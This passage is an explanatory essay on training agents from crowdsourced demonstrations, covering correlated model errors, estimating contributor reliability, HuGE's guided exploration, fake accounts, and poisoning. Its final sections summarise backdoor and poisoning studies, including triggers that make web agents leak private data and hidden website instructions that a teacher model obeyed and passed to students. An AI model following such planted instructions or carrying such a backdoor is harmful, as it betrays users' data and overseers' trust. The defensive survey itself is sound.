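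Machines make the same mistakes partly because they have common origins. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models from one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on their errors. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.67 within families of vision-language models and 0.53 between families.

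Choosing models from different companies therefore only partly helps. In Kohli's test, each of the three most similar pairs contained models from two different companies. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after accounting for company and architecture, so this overlap may increase as models improve.

Choosing models by how they behave may help a little more. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how similarly two models produce text by measuring how well their answers to the same prompts compress together. Groups of five models chosen to be dissimilar gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than other groups of similar ability.

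Combining repeated answers from one model gives mixed results because it removes random errors but not consistent ones. In *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), a vote among one model's answers raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 points. But when small models estimated unknown quantities in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 answers from one model were only as informative as 1.1 independent ones.

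When a group of models votes for the wrong answer, at least one of them may still have the right one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. That last figure overstates what the group knows. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) confirms that the format matters. On the same science questions, at least one model was nearly always right when the models chose from options, but less often when they had to write their own answers.

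These tests all involve answering questions, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that act. But the same problem seems likely when several teachers are derived from one language model, or when agents share one underlying network, as in MOSAIC. Such contributors can still gain from specialising, because each can learn something the others haven't, but they have less to gain from outvoting one another's mistakes.

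## Telling reliable contributors from unreliable ones without an outside check

Majority voting corrects mistakes only if most contributors are right, and that can't be established from their recordings alone. Suppose contributors A and B each drive past a post 100 times. A steers left 90 times and right 10 times, and B does the reverse. If left is the better side, A follows the best policy 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. If right is better, the two figures swap. The recordings have the same probability under both explanations, $0.9^{180} \times 0.1^{20}$, and the two probabilities would still be equal after another thousand drives.

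Statisticians call this an identification problem, because collecting more of the same data can't determine the answer. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, since both explanations are equally simple. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about working out what people want.

Adding contributors solves only part of the problem. Suppose A and B judge many different situations, make mistakes independently, and are right with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$. If left and right are equally likely to be correct, the only informative figure is how often they agree:

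$$p_A\,p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

If two people agree 58% of the time, their accuracies could be 90% and 60%, in either order, or 70% each. Adding a third person can narrow this down. In the earlier example of three people who are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, we can work out from their agreement rates how far each is from guessing at random. But accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates, because reversing which answers are correct doesn't change how often people agree, and this ambiguity remains even in a crowd of a thousand.

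### What can break the tie

The simplest solution is to assume that most contributors are good, but the data alone don't show when this is false. Pan and colleagues compared LEOS-IL with an earlier method, RIL, which assumes that most of the recorded behaviour is optimal. When only half was optimal, RIL scored 102 on the Ant task, while ordinary GAIL, which treats every recording as optimal, scored 1,387. Pan and colleagues attribute RIL's low score to its assumption, although RIL did better than GAIL on Walker2d.

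LEOS-IL also assumes that some recorded pairs could only have come from the best policy and others only from the weaker one. Without this assumption, A's skill would remain unclear even if an expert confirmed that left is better. If A goes left 90% of the time, the best policy might always go left and the weaker one always right, which would make A's expertise level 0.9. Or the best policy might go left 90% of the time and the weaker one 10%, which would make A a perfect expert. The assumption rules out the second explanation, but it fails if weak drivers do everything that good drivers do, only less often. Even when it holds, it doesn't identify which of the two policies is the good one.

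LEOS-IL uses five expert answers to decide whether to reverse its labels. With only one, its reward on Ant fell from 6,085 to 5,434 in the general test and from 5,932 to 5,810 in the low-expertise test. One check is enough when nearly all the labels are right or nearly all are wrong. If 90% are right, a single random check would cause a mistaken reversal 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for five. The expert also has to know the answer, which was easy in a simulation where the researchers knew which policy had produced each pair, but few people could judge a single movement of a four-legged body.

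LEOS-IL's restarts can't replace the expert. They detect when the expertise estimates have collapsed to nearly the same value, but they miss a reversed solution, in which reliable contributors are rated unreliable and unreliable ones reliable, because changing every estimate from $\alpha$ to $1-\alpha$ leaves the variance unchanged.

Task success can take the place of an expert when contributors disagree. If the agent gets past a post on the left but hits it when trying to pass on the right, the result favours the demonstrations that went left. Demo-SCORE uses the robot's rollouts in a similar way. This approach takes robot time, causes some crashes and requires a reliable way to detect success.

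### HuGE: using the crowd only to guide exploration

A project can also limit the harm from mistakes by unreliable contributors it fails to identify. Russo's agent has some of this protection because it judges every policy by its own task, though false reports about the world can still mislead it. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, went further with HuGE (Human Guided Exploration). People's answers influence where the agent explores, but the agent learns how to act from its own experience.

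The usual alternative, as in Crowd-PrefRL, is to train the agent on a reward learned from people's comparisons. With this approach, Marcel Torne says in MIT EECS's *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots*, "the agent would take the reward function too seriously". If the crowd's mistakes give a high reward to the wrong place, the agent may go there and stay.

HuGE repeats these steps:

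1. The agent receives a goal, such as a kitchen with the microwave open.
2. People look at pictures of two states the agent has reached and pick the one closer to the goal, or skip the question.
3. A network called the goal selector learns from their answers to estimate the distance $f(s,g)$ from any state $s$ to the goal $g$. It uses the Bradley–Terry model.
4. The agent chooses a state it has already reached, favouring those that seem close to the goal, and tries to return there.
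5. It then acts at random for a while, which may take it closer.
6. It adds the run to its recordings and retrains its policy on them.

In step 4, the probability of choosing state $s$ is

$$P(s) = \frac{e^{-\alpha f(s,g)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{-\alpha f(s',g)}}$$

where $\alpha$ controls how far the agent trusts the goal selector. Suppose the agent has reached three states with estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3. With $\alpha = 1$, it chooses them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the crowd has the order backwards, the state that is really closest still gets 9% of the attempts, so progress is slower but doesn't stop. With $\alpha = 5$, that state would get only about one attempt in 22,000.

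Step 6 uses a technique called hindsight relabelling, which treats each state the agent reached as if it had been the goal all along. If the robot was trying to open the microwave but opened a cabinet, the run becomes an example of how to open the cabinet. The policy $\pi$ learns to predict the action $a_t$ from the state $s_t$ and a state reached $h$ steps later:

$$\max_\pi \sum_{t,h} \log \pi\left(a_t \mid s_t,\; g = s_{t+h}\right)$$

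This is behaviour cloning with the agent as its own demonstrator. The objective includes no human answers, so a mistaken comparison can't directly train the agent to take a wrong action.

Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks, using a program to answer the comparisons. The table gives the final distance from the goal, averaged over four training runs. Lower is better, and the units differ between tasks.

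| Task | HuGE | Guided by exact distances | Comparisons used as a reward | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross four rooms | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 1.15 |
| Cross a large maze | 0.8 | 0.4 | 18.5 | 29.6 |
| Push an object around walls | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Open three kitchen doors | 0.67 | 1.06 | 3.43 | 11.72 |
| Stack three blocks | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Build a castle from four blocks | 0.36 | 1.00 | 12.54 | 12.87 |

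HuGE did about as well as a version guided by exact distances, and much better than the method that turned comparisons into a reward. That method also used a different learning algorithm, so the gap doesn't come only from how the two methods used the comparisons.

In the four-room task, the researchers also added random errors to the distances on which the answers were based. With large errors, the goal selector favoured three places, only one of which was the goal. The agent took longer but learned to reach all three, so it could still go to the right one on request.

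For the crowd test, 109 volunteers in 13 countries gave 2,678 answers about the simulated kitchen, or about 25 each. The agent learned faster from these answers than from the program's, and did better than with 1,670 answers from four people. The crowd gave 60% more answers than the four people, so that comparison doesn't show that variety helped. The volunteers were acquaintances of the research team and received no pay, which gave them little reason to click carelessly.

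Torne and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to pick and place objects, using about 130 comparisons over at least 20 hours, and to draw the letter U, using 150 comparisons over six hours. The robot started each task with five demonstrations. According to the paper, a single person answered the comparisons for each real-robot test, although MIT EECS's article links the 109 volunteers to these tests.

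HuGE needs someone or something to put the robot back at its starting point after each attempt. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement with a successor called GEAR, in which the robot alternates between heading for the goal and heading back to the start. Without resets, HuGE often chose intermediate states that the robot couldn't reach, and the robot got trapped. GEAR considers only states that seem reachable from the robot's current state, based on its past runs.

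GEAR also worked when the comparisons came from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A wheeled robot learned to cross a living room using 453 comparisons from 40 people over eight hours, and a robot arm learned to push a bowl using 200 comparisons from 22 people in an hour. Each robot started with about ten demonstrations.

Neither project tested deliberate sabotage. If every contributor always picked the state farther from the goal, the guidance would be worse than none. In the three-state example, the state closest to the goal would get 9% of the attempts, compared with a third by chance. A saboteur might also steer a real robot towards places where it could damage something while exploring.

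### Fake accounts

A saboteur can open several accounts and give the same answers from each. Suppose ten honest drivers steer left with values from −0.8 to −0.6, averaging −0.7, and someone records +1 from each of nine fake accounts. Steering by the overall average, about +0.1, hits the post. The median is still −0.6, but with eleven fake accounts it becomes +1.

No rule that uses only the contributors' behaviour can guarantee the right answer once half of them are fake. If ten drivers go left and ten go right, and one group is honest and the other fake, the recordings are the same whichever group is fake. Any such rule must therefore give the same answer in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

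Majority rules can fail well before that point if honest people disagree. If six honest drivers go left and four go right, three fake accounts can change the majority.

Weighting people by how often they agree can make fake accounts more powerful. Suppose ten honest people are each right 70% of the time, and three fake accounts all copy the same random answers. The copies look very reliable because they always agree. In the weighted vote that Chhan and colleagues used, the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix would put all its weight on the copies, because their part of the matrix has an eigenvalue of 3, compared with 2.44 for the honest part. The weighted vote would then be right half the time, while a simple majority vote would be right about 82% of the time. Checking for accounts that agree suspiciously often would catch these copies, but a careful saboteur could vary their answers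 to make them harder to catch.

A few trusted checks can replace the assumption of an honest majority. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, studied workers who rate one another's contributions. A fraction $\alpha$ of the workers are reliable and the rest may coordinate to cause harm. A manager who checks some of the contributions personally can collect almost all the good ones while limiting bad ones to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the collection. If a fraction $\beta$ of the contributions are good, the required numbers of ratings, ignoring logarithmic factors, grow as

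$$\text{manager: } \frac{1}{\beta\epsilon^2}, \qquad \text{each worker: } \frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4}$$

The number of ratings needed from each worker and from the manager does not depend on the size of the crowd. If the share of reliable workers halves, each worker must give eight times as many ratings, but the manager needs to give no more. Halving the permitted share of bad contributions requires four times as many ratings from the manager and 16 times as many from each worker. The result also requires the manager to be able to recognise a good contribution by looking at it.

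### A few poisoned demonstrations

A saboteur can succeed even when almost all contributors are honest. *Poisoning* means putting harmful examples into training data, often to create a *backdoor*, which makes a policy misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Honest contributors have never recorded anything with the trigger present, so the policy learns what to do there only from the saboteur's few examples, no matter how many honest examples cover other situations.

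In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) added a trigger to 2.3% of the recorded images from simulated car racing and left every action unchanged. When the trigger appeared, the policy trained on this data took the attacker's chosen action about 96% of the time, compared with 31% for a clean policy. Without the trigger, its average reward was 839, compared with 841 for the clean policy. The timing of the triggers mattered because errors compound. A limited number of triggers at random moments lowered the reward from 833 to 795, while the same number at critical moments lowered it to −4,732.

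Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tested a real robot arm that moves a toy brick to a target. They added three poisoned recordings to 320 clean ones. The arm still succeeded about half the time on normal instructions but never when the instruction contained the trigger word. A single poisoned recording reduced success with the trigger to 6.7%. Some of this drop came from the word being unfamiliar, since even the clean policy succeeded only 27.8% of the time when it appeared.

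Other attacks on robot policies use similarly small amounts of poisoned data. *State Backdoor* (2026) reports success rates above 90% with 10% of the data poisoned, and *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes an attack that replaces five of 500 demonstrations.

Software agents are also vulnerable to poisoned data. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned recordings used to train language models to browse websites and use tools. With 1% of the web data poisoned, a trigger made the agent leak private information in 99.1% of tasks. In the tool-use test, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 worked about 1% of the time and 100 worked 97% of the time. A small trial could therefore miss a danger that appears with slightly more data.

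Even honest contributors can supply corrupted demonstrations. Boisvert and colleagues also hid instructions in the websites and tools that a teacher model used while recording demonstrations. The teacher followed them, and students trained on its recordings followed the same instructions in 92% to 100% of tasks. Before this training, the instructions had worked in 41% of web tasks and 17% of tool-use tasks.

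### Why ordinary checks miss sabotage

Skill estimates are unlikely to expose this kind of sabotage, because someone would look like an expert if 97% of their recordings were excellent. Task success doesn't expose it either, though it can settle an honest disagreement. When Boisvert and colleagues gave a poisoned agent further training that rewarded it for completing clean tasks, its success rate rose from 35% to 45%, but the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the bad behaviour was never penalised. Training on thousands of clean demonstrations also failed to remove backdoors.

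Automatic screening did little better. Four models designed to detect harmful content caught at most 7.8% of the directly poisoned examples, and the one that caught the most also flagged 52% of harmless tool-use data. On the web recordings with hidden instructions, the best screening model caught 69% with no false alarms. That still left more than 370 poisoned examples, and 225 had been enough for a backdoor to start working in the earlier web test.

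Records of where data came from make it easier to trace and remove a bad source, but according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), they don't by themselves establish that a system behaves safely. Limits on what the agent may do, such as a maximum speed for a robot or a list of approved websites, can reduce the damage from a backdoor even if no one finds it. In HuGE, the people who compare pictures never supply actions, which closes off one route for an attack, but the starting demonstrations could still be poisoned.

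Limiting each person's share of the data offers only limited protection. If 100 people contribute equally, each supplies 1%, which was enough in both the web test and the robot-arm test. A stricter rule would keep a behaviour only if several people with verified identities had recorded it independently. This would prevent a lone saboteur from deciding what the agent does when the trigger appears, but it would also discard a rare and useful skill, such as picking up a dropped shirt, if only one person had recorded it.
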